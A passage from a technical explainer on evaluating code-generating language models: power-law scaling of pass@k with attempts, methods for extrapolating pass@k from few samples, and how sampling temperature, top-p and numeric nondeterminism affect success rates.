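Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula often fits the whole curve. In the notation that later papers use, it is

−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to each model and benchmark. When the score is near 100%, the left side is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved (at a score of 90%, it is 0.105). The right side is a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by the same factor, 10^(−b). The fit is looser than the well-known laws relating a model's training compute to its error, and it is visibly poor for some models and tasks.

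A power law is surprising here because failures on any single problem should disappear much faster, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.2, it is 11% after ten attempts, 1.2% after 20 and 0.01% after 40. Under a power law with exponent b = 0.35, each halving of the unsolved share takes about seven times as many attempts.

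Their explanation is that a benchmark contains many problems with very small p. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the problems with p well above 1/k, while those with p well below 1/k are mostly unsolved. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If problems become only gradually rarer as p approaches 0, that share also falls slowly, even though the chance of failing all k attempts at any given problem falls exponentially with k.

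Schaeffer and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let f(p) be the density of problems at success probability p, so that the area under f between two values is the share of problems between them. If there are positive constants C and b such that

f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1) for p close to 0,

then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, so Γ(b) is just a number that depends on b. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the score follows this power law at large k, then f must have this form near zero. In words, the score approaches 100% as a power of the number of attempts exactly when the very hard problems thin out as a power of p. The exponent b measures how fast they thin out. With b = 0.35, problems with p below 0.001 are 45% as common as problems with p below 0.01.

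The main steps of the proof are short:

1. The unsolved share after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k f(p) over all p from 0 to 1.
2. When k is large, (1 − p)^k is negligible unless p is around 1/k or smaller. There it is close to e^(−kp), and f(p) is close to C p^(b−1).
3. Writing u = kp takes a factor k^(−b) out of the integral. What remains is C times the integral of u^(b−1) e^(−u), which is C × Γ(b).
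4. The unsolved share is now small, so −log(pass@k) is nearly equal to it.

If every problem has the same p, or if no problem has a p below some minimum, the average falls exponentially and there is no power law.

A third model with a pass@1 of 20% shows the difference. Its success probabilities follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) for p between 0 and 1. With α = 0.35 and β = 1.4, the average is 0.2, and α corresponds to b in the theorem.

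| How p varies over the problems | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on a fifth of them, 0 on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Beta distribution | 20% | 55% | 79% | 91% |
| 0.2 on all of them | 20% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

In the middle row, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unsolved share by a little more than half, from 45% to 21% to 9%.

The value 0.35 comes from *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024), which modelled pass@k with a beta distribution. Levi fitted it to the code and mathematics results of Brown and colleagues and found exponents of around 0.35. His formula also multiplies the whole curve by a ceiling, the highest score the language model could ever reach, because a real model may never solve some problems.

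Levi showed that much the same curve also results if attempts partly repeat each other, so that k attempts are worth only 1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ) independent ones, for some constant κ. With a suitable κ, this fits about as well at large k, even if every problem is equally hard. Telling the two explanations apart requires counts for individual problems, not just the average curve. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted those counts for mathematics questions, not code, and saw the exponential fall on each problem. Brown and colleagues also drew their attempts independently, so I expect the same from their code data.

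Two papers look at where the exponent comes from. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives the same rule for a simple linear model that can be solved exactly. Once that model has no systematic error, the exponent depends only on how common the hardest inputs are. *DecompRL* (2026), which is about writing modular code, treats the log of the number of attempts a problem needs as its difficulty. Brown's formula then implies that difficulties follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values. One interpretation is that a problem is as hard as its hardest part, though no measurement of the parts supports this.

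The theorem describes what happens as the score nears 100%, and small models on hard problems often score far below that. Gemma-2B solved 7.1% of CodeContests after 10,000 attempts per problem. A power law may still fit its curve over that range, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. If the model can never solve some of the problems, the score levels off below 100% and the power law eventually stops fitting.

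### Predicting the curve from a few attempts

The standard estimator needs at least k attempts per problem, so a team that wants pass@1,000 but can afford only ten attempts has to extrapolate. A common method plots the scores for small k on logarithmic axes and extends a straight line through them. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give four reasons to distrust the line:

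- The points are not independent. For a single problem, the estimate at one k fixes the estimates at all the others, because they all come from the same count of passes.
- The points are not equally reliable, although the fit treats them as if they were. With p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the standard deviation is 1 point for pass@1 and 48 points for pass@100.
- Some benchmarks don't follow a power law.
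- A power law usually appears only at large k, and the line learns from small k.

The last problem can cause large errors. Suppose the unsolved share is 0.5/k + 0.3/k^0.1. The first term shrinks quickly and accounts for most of the early improvement, while the second shrinks slowly. A straight line on log-log axes through the unsolved shares at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts a pass@1,000 of 96%, but the true value is 85%.

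Kazdan and colleagues' version uses a straight line for the log of pass@k itself, so its predictions can exceed 100%. In the beta example above, the score rises from 20% to 55% between one and ten attempts, so the line predicts 153% for 100 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues saw such impossible predictions on real data. Brown and colleagues' formula can't exceed 100%, but it has the other weaknesses.

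A better approach is to estimate how p varies across problems and calculate the curve from that. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the observed pass rates into bins and fitted a distribution to them. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the straight line's, and the line would have needed 100 to 10,000 times as many attempts to do as well. Kazdan and colleagues later found that the binning makes problems look harder than they are, so the method underestimates pass@k at large k.

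They replaced the bins with a beta-binomial fit, which works directly on the counts:

1. Assume that p varies over the problems according to a beta distribution with unknown α and β.
2. For each problem, calculate the probability of seeing s passes in n attempts, averaged over all the values that p could have. This is C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function.
3. Choose the α and β that make the observed counts for all the problems together most probable.
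4. Calculate pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) for any k.

The benefit of the fit is clearest for problems with no passes. Their observed pass rate is 0, but some may be hard rather than impossible for the model, and the fit uses results from the other problems to estimate how likely that is. With α = 0.35 and β = 1.4, after ten failed attempts at a problem, the estimated chance that the next attempt passes is still 3%.

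Kazdan and colleagues also changed how they allocate attempts, giving each new one to a problem with the fewest passes so far and, among those, to one with the fewest attempts. Their variance formula supports this because it shows that, for pass@k, attempts are most informative on problems with p near 1/(2k), which is 0.05% for k = 1,000. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses a related idea, dropping each problem as soon as the model solves it. A problem remains unsolved after n rounds with probability (1 − p)^n, so the remaining set becomes progressively harder. If the original density of p near zero has the power form in the theorem, the distribution of p among the remaining problems approaches a beta distribution, and the exponent can be inferred from the rate at which the model keeps solving them.

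How much better are the predictions? Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on the recorded results of Brown and colleagues for CodeContests, among other data, with 10,000 attempts per problem as the reference. It came closest to the true curve overall, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. They also ran an artificial test with 64 problems, four attempts per problem on average, and p spread evenly between 0 and 1. These are the typical errors for pass@1,000, as square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper:

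| Method | Same number of attempts for every problem | More attempts on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binned beta fit | 17 points | 5 points |
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

This test has two advantages that real benchmarks lack: its even spread is itself a beta distribution, and the true answer is 99.9%.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) makes the assumed distribution more flexible and adds error bars. It fits a mixture of up to four beta distributions, which can describe a benchmark with separate clusters of easy and hard problems. On mathematics and science questions with 80 recorded attempts each, the method used ten attempts per question to predict the average of pass@1 to pass@60 with an error of 2.9 points, compared with 5.1 for plugging in the observed pass rates. For pass^60, the chance that all 60 attempts succeed, the error fell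 from 12.0 points to 4.9.

The improvement may not come from the mixture's extra flexibility, since the selection rule always selected a single beta distribution on the largest set, which had 3,600 science questions and five attempts at each. The number of questions probably matters more. With 30 questions and five attempts at each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. If the width shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, HumanEval's 164 problems would give intervals of about 11 to 13 points, which is too wide to separate similar models. Tironi and colleagues recommend the standard estimator when there are at least k attempts, and the mixture for larger k and for calculating the intervals.

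### Where extrapolation fails for small models

All these methods need some passing attempts, and a small model may not produce any on hard problems. Gemma-2B's average p on CodeContests is 0.02%, so ten attempts at each of 128 problems would produce no passing program about three times in four. Those results would give no sign that the score reaches 7.1% with 10,000 attempts per problem. Even 10,000 attempts in total, about 78 per problem, would yield two passes on average, which is too few to determine the shape of a distribution.

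Predictions can also be too high. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark in which half the problems have p = 0.3 and the other half are impossible, so pass@1,000 is 50%. With the same number of attempts for every problem, their method overestimated the score because a beta distribution cannot represent a group of problems with p exactly zero and treats them as very hard. Concentrating the attempts on the unsolved problems corrected the estimate much faster.

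Another remedy is to assume that a share z of the problems have p = 0 and fit a beta distribution to the rest. This multiplies the predicted curve by 1 − z, which has the same effect as Levi's ceiling. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues tested such models on CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval in a 2026 workshop paper, *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. They found the separate share of zeros particularly informative when many problems have p near zero, as is usual for a small model on contest problems.

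Ten failed attempts can hardly distinguish an impossible problem from a hard one with p = 0.001. Yet with 1,000 attempts, the model would have a 63% chance of solving the hard problem at least once and no chance of solving the impossible one. A prediction based on only ten attempts therefore depends mostly on the assumed distribution. Kazdan and colleagues' reference data had 10,000 attempts per problem, which is too few to measure success probabilities below about one in 10,000, so they could not check their predictions on harder problems.

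## What temperature does to a single attempt

Before it has probabilities, a language model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T divides the scores first. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, write it in this form:

P(token i) = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σ e^(sⱼ/T)

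Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of only three tokens, whose scores are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes how much more likely one token is than another, but not the order of the tokens. It raises the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities at T = 1 to the power 1/T. If one token is 2.7 times as likely as another at T = 1, it is 7.3 times as likely at T = 0.5 (2.7 squared) and 1.6 times as likely at T = 2 (the square root of 2.7).

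### Small changes over a whole program

These changes look small for one token, but they compound over a whole program. If each step in the earlier 100-token example has one good token at 99% and one bad token at 1%, then 37% of programs work at T = 1. Lowering T to 0.67 raises the good token's probability to 99.9%, and 90% of programs work. Raising T to 1.5 lowers it to 95.5%, and only 1% of programs work.

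That argument favours the lowest possible temperature, but it assumes that the most probable token is always a good one. Suppose the program also has one difficult step, such as choosing between "less than" and "less than or equal to", where the model gives 60% to one option and 40% to the other. The chance of a working program now depends on which of the two is right:

| Temperature | Right option has 60% at T = 1 | Right option has 40% at T = 1 |
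|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

In the first column, randomness only lowers the chance of success. In the second, the model can't choose the right option without some randomness, but too much causes errors in the 100 routine tokens, so the best temperature is about 0.6.

### Cutting off the tail

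Real vocabularies have a long tail of tokens that make no sense at a given point, and high temperatures give that tail a lot of weight. If a good token has a probability of 95% at T = 1 and 1,000 bad tokens share the other 5% equally, then at T = 1.5 the good token falls to 42%. Each bad token is still very unlikely, but together they now have 58%. If a single bad token had the whole 5% at T = 1, the good token would only fall to 88%.

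Two common settings remove the tail before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases the software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. (These letters have nothing to do with the k in pass@k or the success probability p.)

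At each step, top-p keeps few tokens when a handful hold most of the probability, and many when it is spread out. But the usual software applies the temperature first, so top-p removes fewer bad tokens at high temperatures. In the example with 1,000 bad tokens, a top-p of 0.9 removes all of them at T = 1 but keeps more than 800 at T = 1.5. A top-k of 20 would keep only 19 of them at any temperature, and the good token would have a 97% chance of being sampled at T = 1.5.

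Basit, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *PennyCoder*, measured the combined effect of temperature and top-p on a small model. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 further on code for PennyLane, a library for quantum computing, and tested it on 264 tasks. These are the pass rates in percent:

| Temperature | top-p 0 | top-p 0.5 | top-p 1 (no cut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
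| 0.5 | 42.4 | 44.3 | 37.9 |
| 1 | 38.6 | 33.3 | 5.7 |

At T = 1, the model solved 15 tasks without top-p truncation and 88 with a top-p of 0.5. A temperature therefore means little unless the top-p is also known.

### Greedy decoding

As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. Greedy decoding is this limit, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling. Setting top-k to 1 has the same effect at any temperature.

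In principle, greedy decoding gives one fixed program per problem, so each problem scores 0 or 1. Every further attempt would produce the same program, so pass@k equals pass@1 for every k.

The greedy program isn't always the most probable program, because greedy decoding chooses each token without considering what follows it. Suppose a model starts a function with a loop 60% of the time and with a call to a built-in function 40% of the time. After the loop token, it has three possible continuations, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. After the call, it writes the same ending 90% of the time. Greedy decoding produces the most likely loop program, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, even though the program with the built-in function has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

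A greedy score also differs from the average over many sampled attempts. If only the program with the built-in function is correct, greedy decoding scores 0 on this problem, while sampling at T = 1 succeeds 36% of the time. If only the three loop programs are correct, greedy decoding scores 1, while sampling succeeds 60% of the time. Over a whole benchmark, the greedy score can therefore be higher or lower than pass@1 at T = 1.

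### Why temperature zero still varies

Temperature zero involves no random draw, but in practice the same model can still write different programs for the same prompt because of rounding.

Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format whose values near 1 are about 0.008 apart. Because each result is rounded to one of these values, the order of addition can change a sum. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.008. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again.

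The order of addition must also change between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics card returns identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data. But a server processes requests in batches, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a user can get different scores from one run to the next because their request lands in different batches, even if the calculation is fully repeatable for a given batch.

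The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case where "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can differ completely.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, first alone and then in four different batches. Three of the batches gave the same output as the run alone, but in a batch of eight identical prompts the text differed from token 58 onwards. Because the test used only one prompt, it shows that batching can change greedy output but not how often this happens.

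Yuan and colleagues measured how much it affects scores. They ran four models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics card, two or four cards, and three batch sizes. This is the standard deviation of the score on the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, in percentage points:

| Model | BF16 | FP32 (32-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 0.0 |
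| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2.3 | 0.3 |

The two DeepSeek models write out long chains of reasoning, so they encounter more near-ties between the most likely tokens. A single greedy run of such a model can easily score 2 points higher or lower than a run on other hardware, and repeated greedy attempts are not always identical.

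Programs with different text can still get the same score. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 distinct programs per experiment at temperature zero, and all of them were correct. They differed in details such as variable names and comments. Variation is less likely to be harmless when a small model often fails, and the standard deviations in the table show that some of the changes turn a pass into a failure or the reverse.

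Running everything in FP32 almost removes the variation, but Yuan and colleagues say this doubles memory use and running time. They also offer a version that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which needs 34% less memory than full FP32. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes another remedy, a mode of the SGLang server software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The number format also has to stay the same. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), Du, Khan and colleagues got different greedy outputs from the same model on the same hardware when they switched between two 16-bit formats.

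### One problem at many temperatures

A temperature profile shows a problem's success probability at each temperature. The two columns of the worked example above are simple profiles, and real ones have similar shapes. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured profiles for Qwen3-0.6B and three larger models: Mistral 7B, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. They used LiveCodeBench and two non-coding benchmarks, and typically drew 1,500 attempts per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, or about 10,000 for harder coding problems.

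Nearly every profile had one of two shapes:

- The success probability starts at 1 at temperature zero and falls towards 0 as the temperature rises. The greedy program is correct, and randomness can only spoil it.
- It starts at 0, rises to a peak at some positive temperature, and then falls. The greedy program is wrong, but the model can write a correct one.

Without rounding effects, greedy decoding always produces the same program for a given problem, and that program either passes or fails, so each profile starts at 1 or 0. At very high temperatures the model writes nonsense, so every profile ends near 0. Both endpoints are therefore expected, and the main finding is that each profile has only one peak between them.

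The evidence for that is a little weaker than the paper's smooth curves suggest, because the fitting method forces each curve to have a single peak. Orly and colleagues report that very few problems departed from the pattern, and most of those departures were hard to distinguish from sampling error. They also left out problems whose best success probability was below 0.1%, since a handful of passes is too few to determine a curve. The shapes of the curves for the very hardest problems are therefore unknown.

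For some problems of the second type, the success rate peaks at a temperature just above zero. These problems are usually easy, and a little randomness is enough to move the model off the wrong answer it gives at temperature zero. A greedy test counts such a problem as a failure, although the model would solve it on many attempts at a slightly higher temperature.

Harder problems also tend to be more sensitive to temperature. Orly and colleagues define a problem's efficient range as the temperatures at which its success probability is at least half of its peak value. On LiveCodeBench, this range narrowed for all four models as problems became harder, though only slowly.

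### Which temperature gives the best pass@1

Pass@1 at a given temperature is the average height of all the profiles there. Raising the temperature from zero lowers the profiles that start at 1 and, at first, lifts those that start at 0. The best temperature for a single attempt therefore depends on how many problems of each type a model has. These are the averages that Orly and colleagues found on LiveCodeBench, in percent:

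| Temperature | Qwen3-0.6B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 17.8 | 58.5 | 34.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 18.6 | 58.3 | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 18.1 | 58.0 | 38.9 |
| 0.7 | 5.1 | 17.1 | 57.6 | 40.2 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 15.4 | 57.4 | 40.8 |
| 1.0 | 3.6 | 14.3 | 57.3 | 40.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 56.3 | 21.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.1 | 0.7 |

Each column covers only the problems that the model solved at least 0.1% of the time at its best temperature, which is 85 problems for Qwen3-0.6B and 646 for Qwen3-8B. The columns are therefore not benchmark scores and can't be compared with each other.

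Qwen3-0.6B scored almost five times as high at T = 0.7 as at T = 0.1. At T = 0.1 it solved about one of its 85 problems on average, so its greedy program must be wrong on nearly all of them, and randomness can do little to lower its score. Qwen3-8B's score hardly changed with temperature up to T = 1.5, probably because the model gives its top-ranked tokens very high probabilities. Mistral 7B, an older model of similar size, lost almost a quarter of its score between T = 0.3 and T = 1.0.

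Older studies make low temperatures look better than this. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding on HumanEval with the average of 128 attempts at T = 1 and no top-p cut, using models from 2023 and 2024:

| Model | Greedy | Average at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 28.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 40.9 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.7 | 48.2 |
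| Yi-1.5-6B | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 55.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 | 84.1 |

All of the small models lost 12 to 27 points. The three Qwen2 models lost similar numbers of points, but the smallest lost 61% of its score and the largest lost 29%. Llama-3-8B ranked above both Yi models with greedy decoding but below both with sampling.

The main weakness of this comparison is that it tests only greedy decoding and plain sampling at T = 1. Sampling at T = 1 was a poor choice for these models, but a temperature of 0.2 or 0.5 might have matched or beaten greedy decoding. The scores of single runs also varied too much. For Qwen2-7B, their standard deviation was 4.7 points, but independent attempts at 164 problems can produce at most 3.9, so something else probably differed between the runs.

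Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, did include a middle setting. Their main subject is a method that blocks tokens which would break a language's rules, but they also ran every model without it. These are the average scores without blocking over ten runs on a TypeScript version of HumanEval with 159 problems:

| Model | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
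|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7 | 33.6 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3 | 49.9 | 40.8 |

Gemma-2-2B did best at the lowest temperature, including on MBPP, where its score fell from 50.4% to 49.1% and then 43.3% as temperature rose. This was partly because fewer of its programs compiled, with the share on HumanEval falling from 91.8% at T = 0.1 to 83.3% at T = 1. Temperature had little effect on the two larger Gemma models, but size isn't the whole explanation, because CodeLlama-34B, from 2023, lost even more than Gemma-2-2B.

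Among the smallest models in these studies, then, Gemma-2-2B does best at temperature 0.1 and Qwen3-0.6B at 0.7. This difference may be due more to the problems than to the models. Gemma-2-2B solves about a third of HumanEval at low temperature, so on many problems its success rate starts high and can only fall as temperature rises. Qwen3-0.6B was tested on contest problems on which its greedy program almost always fails.

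In the quantum-computing test by Basit and colleagues, the model solved the most tasks, 117, at a moderate setting of T = 0.5 and top-p = 0.5, compared with 112 to 114 at temperature zero. This lead of three to five tasks is too small to show that moderate randomness helped, because the counts varied more than that between settings that should be equivalent. A top-p of 0 should leave only the most probable token, whatever the temperature, yet with that setting the model solved 112 tasks at T = 0.5 and 102 at T = 1.

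*EVALOOOP* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of test and found no effect on average. A model writes a program, describes it in words, and writes a new program from that description, repeating this until the program fails its tests. On MBPP+, 13 models lasted an average of 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. This average can hide gains for some models and losses for others, since it includes models as different as Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's o4-mini. The test also measures the number of rounds, not pass@1.

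Renze and Guven also found no significant effect of temperature between 0 and 1, for nine models released between 2022 and 2024. But they used multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and many chains of reasoning can lead to it. A program has to be right almost everywhere, so its errors compound, unlike those on a multiple-choice exam. Above T = 1, their results do resemble those for code, with GPT-3.5's accuracy dropping quickly and reaching zero at about 1.6.

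For a single attempt with a small model, a temperature of about 0.5 seems a reasonable default. It scored within roughly 2 points of the best tested temperature for every model under 10 billion parameters in the tables from Orly and colleagues and from Biagiola and colleagues. But at T = 0.5, the model of Basit and colleagues scored 6 points below its best result until a top-p of 0.5 excluded the least likely tokens. With more attempts per problem, the best temperature is usually higher.

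## Why the best temperature depends on the number of attempts

A temperature that gives the best score with one attempt per problem can be a poor choice with twenty. Suppose a benchmark has only two problems, and a model has these success probabilities:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 0.9 | 0 |
| High temperature | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The model's favourite program is right for A and wrong for B. At the high temperature it spoils A more often, but now and then it finds a solution to B. Averaging pass@k over the two problems gives:

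| Attempts per problem | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 47% |
| 3 | 50% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 61% |
| 20 | 50% | 82% |

The high temperature starts to score higher at the third attempt. By then, a model sampling at the low temperature has almost certainly solved A, and it can never solve B, so further attempts add almost nothing to its score.

The best temperature for a single problem is the same for every k, because the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k always rises with p. It is whichever temperature gives the highest p, which is the low one for A and the high one for B. The best temperature for a whole benchmark changes with k only because problems have different best temperatures and k changes how much a change in each problem's p affects the average score. Raising p by a small amount d raises a problem's pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) × d. At k = 1,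 the multiplier of d is 1 for every problem. At k = 20, it is practically zero for a problem with p = 0.9 and about 7.5 for one with p = 0.05.

Researchers usually explain this as a trade-off between the quality of each attempt and the variety among them. At a low temperature, most attempts resemble the model's most likely program, and if that program is wrong, generating it twenty times is no better than generating it once. A higher temperature produces more errors, but pass@k requires only one of the k attempts to pass. The added variety helps only if it raises the chance that an attempt passes on problems the model would otherwise miss.

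### The first measurements

Chen and colleagues plotted pass@k at several temperatures for the 679-million-parameter Codex and took the highest curve at each k. The best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100. They used a top-p of 0.95 throughout, which probably reduced the errors caused by higher temperatures.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" used a temperature of 0.6 for the APPS problems so that one set of programs could cover everything from one attempt to 1,000. The paper notes that a lower temperature could have improved the single-attempt scores. The sixfold rise on the introductory problems from one attempt to 1,000 therefore somewhat exaggerates how much extra attempts improve on a well-tuned single attempt.

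Codex-S, a version of Codex trained on standalone functions that came with tests, did best at slightly higher temperatures than Codex for every k above 1. Its pass@1 scores use temperature 0, and its pass@100 scores use temperature 1. Averaged over model sizes, Codex-S beat Codex by 6.5 points on pass@1 and 15.1 points on pass@100.

Chen and colleagues suspected that Codex-S needed a higher temperature because its probabilities were concentrated on fewer programs. Softmax sampling divides each token score by the temperature, so if further training only multiplied every score by 1.5, the trained model at T = 1.2 would have the same probabilities as the original at T = 0.8. Real training also changes which tokens rank highest, so the correspondence is only rough.

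### How training shifts the best temperature

Later models show a similar shift. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, first saw it in three versions of Mistral 7B on mathematics problems, using the most common answer among the attempts as the final answer. The base model did best at the lowest temperatures, the instruction-tuned version at higher ones, and a version trained on similar mathematics problems at the highest.

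They then ran 13 models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the first 100 problems of MBPP. The ranges below are the temperatures that scored within 2 points of each model's best with 128 attempts per problem:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B v1.5 | 0.7–0.9 | 1.1–1.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.7–0.9 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.7–1.1 | 0.7–1.1 |
| Yi-Coder-9B | 0.7–1.3 | 0.9–1.5 |
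| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5–0.9 | 0.7–1.1 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.7–0.9 |

On 100 problems, a 2-point difference is two problems, so a one-step shift in any single row could be chance, but five of the six pairs moved upwards and none moved down. A setting that suits single attempts does poorly here. Averaged over the 13 models, a temperature of 0.1 scored 22.5 points below each model's best, 0.5 scored 5.1 below, 0.7 scored 1.5 below, 0.9 scored 0.9 below, and 1.1 scored 4.2 below.

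Why should training have this effect? Reinforcement learning on code, which rewards a model for programs that pass tests, offers a clue. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k: Redundancy-Aware RLVR for Multi-Sample Code Generation*, trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in several ways. They drew 200 programs per problem and measured how alike the programs were with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that largely ignores variable names and formatting. These are the average changes from the untrained models over 2,745 comparisons, each covering one problem before and after training:

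| What the training rewarded | pass@1 | pass@100 | Share of comparisons where programs became more varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every passing program | +9.5 points | +10.6 points | 36% |
| A group in which any program passes | +4.5 points | +12.4 points | 67% |
| Passing programs, plus being unlike the others | +16.4 points | +17.3 points | 77% |

The first two rows resemble the choice between a low and a high temperature, in that one is better for a single attempt and the other for many. The last row improved on both, so this trade-off isn't inevitable. Training that rewards both reliability and variety can increase them together, which changing the temperature alone can't do.

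Raising the temperature adds variety, but it can also add errors. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in 14 language models, using open-ended text such as stories, where many continuations are acceptable. They found that a few valid tokens had most of the probability, followed by a long tail of valid and invalid tokens mixed together. Raising the temperature moved much of the probability to invalid tokens, and no cut-off by rank could separate the two kinds. Larger models did only slightly better. Code is usually stricter about the next token, so the problem could well be worse there. This may be one reason why the best temperatures for MBPP stay near 1 even with 128 attempts.

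### Which problems decide

Orly and colleagues, whose temperature profiles appear in the previous section, calculated pass@k on LiveCodeBench at every temperature they tested. The best single temperature was:

| Attempts | Qwen3-0.6B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 256 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 1,024 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

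The usual rule, more attempts and therefore more heat, holds for Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B but not for the other two. To explain such patterns, Orly and colleagues define the hardness of a problem as the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance (1 − 1/e) of at least one pass:

H = −1 / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is close to 1/p. A problem with p = 0.05 has a hardness of 19.5, and one with p = 0.01 has a hardness of 99.5. Hardness depends on the temperature, and a problem's overall hardness is its lowest value at any temperature. In this notation the success formula becomes

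pass@k = 1 − e^(−k/H).

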